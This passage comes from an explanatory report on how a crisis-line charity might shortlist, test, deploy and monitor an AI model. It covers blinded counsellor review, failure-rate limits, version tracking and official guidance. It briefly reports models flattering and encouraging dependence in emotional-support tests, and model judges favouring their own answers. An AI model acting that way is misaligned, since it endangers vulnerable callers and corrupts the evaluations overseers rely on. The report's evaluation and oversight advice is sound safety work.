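The next step is to make a shortlist, and leaderboards help with this. The SAGE results suggest that the charity can safely drop models hundreds of points below Arena's leaders. Within the leading group, it should ignore small differences in score and include models from several companies. Arena's factuality ranking, launched in July 2026, combines preference with the accuracy of the answers. That ranking and the Alignment Index can each add a candidate that the general ranking would miss. The charity will rule out other models because of cost, language or the protection of callers' data. Suppose three models remain.

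The charity then looks for a validated specialised test, one whose scores agree with the judgement of qualified people or with what later happened to users. The existing tests of emotional skill don't cover the charity's most dangerous conversations. SAGE leaves out professional counselling, and SocialArena excludes suicide. CogManip has 200 scenarios about emotional support, in which flattery and encouraging dependence were especially common, but its judge's ratings agreed only moderately with people's. The charity can use such results to decide what to look for, but it still needs a test of its own.

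For that test, experienced volunteers write 300 situations in which the caller is at risk. Some callers say so openly, some hint at it, and some deny it at first. Volunteers play the callers in full conversations, and each model runs with the instructions and software that the charity intends to use. A smaller set of ordinary conversations shows whether a model mistakes everyday distress for an emergency.

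Two crisis counsellors read each transcript without knowing which model produced it, and a third decides when they disagree. They mark severe failures before saying which conversation they prefer, so that a warm manner can't make up for a dangerous omission. The charity also adds some transcripts with known failures to find out how many the counsellors miss. A model judge could read the transcripts for less money, but Arena found that such judges chose their own responses 70% more often than people did. If the charity uses one, the judge should come from a company with no model on the shortlist.

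Here are some invented results.

| Model | Comparisons won | Severe failures in 300 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 58% | 6 | 3.9% |
| L | 51% | 0 | 1.0% |
| M | 41% | 0 | 1.0% |

The charity rejects K, although the counsellors liked it best. L and M both meet the limit for supervised use, so the charity can use the counsellors' preferences to choose between them, and it chooses L. If L had failed once and M not at all, the test would not have shown that M was safer, because a difference of one failure could easily be due to chance.

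The charity must then make sure the model it uses is the one it tested. The two versions of GPT-4o that came first and sixteenth on SAGE had the same name, so the charity needs to record the exact version, along with the reasoning setting, instructions and software. It should ask the supplier for notice before any of these change, and repeat at least part of the test when they do. DeepSeek-V3.2's results in CogManip suggest that a new line in the instructions can matter as much as a new version.

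Volunteers watch every conversation from the first day and record near misses as well as failures. At 10,000 conversations a year, the service would reach 3,000 in under four months. That could show an overall failure rate below 0.1%, but if only one caller in ten is at risk, just 300 of those conversations would be with at-risk callers, and the limit for that group would still be 1%. Reaching 3,000 at-risk conversations would take three years, or somewhat less if the live record is combined with the earlier test and the model hasn't changed. Until then, a volunteer should keep watching whenever someone may be at risk.

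The charity should also decide beforehand when it would switch the model off, and prevent the model from doing anything a volunteer can't undo, such as closing a case. Kudish's backups served a similar purpose.

Developers combine several kinds of evidence too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. A buyer can run a small audit by asking a few volunteers to spend a day trying to make the chosen model fail. Because the volunteers are looking for its worst behaviour, their success rate isn't an estimate of how often the model will fail with real callers.

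### Official guidance

Official bodies recommend several of the same steps. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21. It requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, in ways that reflect expected real-world results, and to monitor it afterwards. An agency without access to the model's code or data must test it another way, such as by sending it questions and observing the answers. A small charity that uses a commercial model also lacks that access and can test the model the same way.

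The US National Institute of Standards and Technology warned in its July 2024 profile for generative AI that passing an exam designed for people, such as a professional licensing exam, does not guarantee that a system is valid or reliable in that profession. The warning applies at least as strongly to a preference leaderboard, which doesn't check whether answers are correct.

The World Health Organization's guidance on large multimodal models in health care, first published in 2024, recommends that independent parties audit widely used systems after release and publish the results separately for each type of user. An average can hide failures that mostly affect one group. For instance, a crisis line's model might interpret adults' messages well but miss the way teenagers talk about self-harm.

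None of these documents includes a maximum acceptable number of severe failures. The buyer has to set that number, because it depends on how the failures would affect people and on what would happen without the model.

### If a full test costs too much

A small organisation could fairly object that it can't afford any of this. Testing three models with 300 conversations each means 900 conversations. If a volunteer spends 15 minutes playing the caller in each one and two counsellors spend 10 minutes each reading it, the test takes 525 hours, or $21,000 at $40 an hour. Doing nothing also carries a risk, since people who give up after 20 minutes may come to harm that would not show up in any test of a model.

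Testing in stages saves more than half of this. The charity could start with 30 conversations per model. If a model fails in 10% of conversations, this would reveal at least one failure about 96 times in 100. The charity would then continue to 300 conversations with only the most promising model. In total, this would take 360 conversations and 210 hours, and cost $8,400. If the chosen model is as bad as model A, the first severe failure will appear after about 50 conversations on average, and the charity can stop early and try the next most promising model.

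Organisations that do similar work can also share a test. Ten crisis lines could each write 30 scenarios and all use the results, provided they run the same version of the model with much the same instructions. Each would still need a small test of whatever it does differently, such as working in another language.

Public measures of conduct are free and can rule out a poor candidate, but they can't show that a model is safe for a crisis line. The Alignment Index draws on agents' everyday work, and Arena's safety ranking tests whether models help people who want to do harm. A model could do well on both and still fail to notice that someone is in danger.

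The cheapest option is to give the model a safer job. It could tell callers how long the wait is, or draft replies that a volunteer reads before sending. A dangerous draft reaches the caller only if the volunteer misses it. If volunteers caught 90% of them, model A's failure rate would fall from 2% to 0.2%, the same as model B's without review. Volunteers may catch fewer as they grow used to good drafts, so the charity should test them with an occasional bad one. After 100 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the model's own failure rate is 3%. That is too high for a model that talks to callers alone, but it may be acceptable for drafts that a trained person checks.
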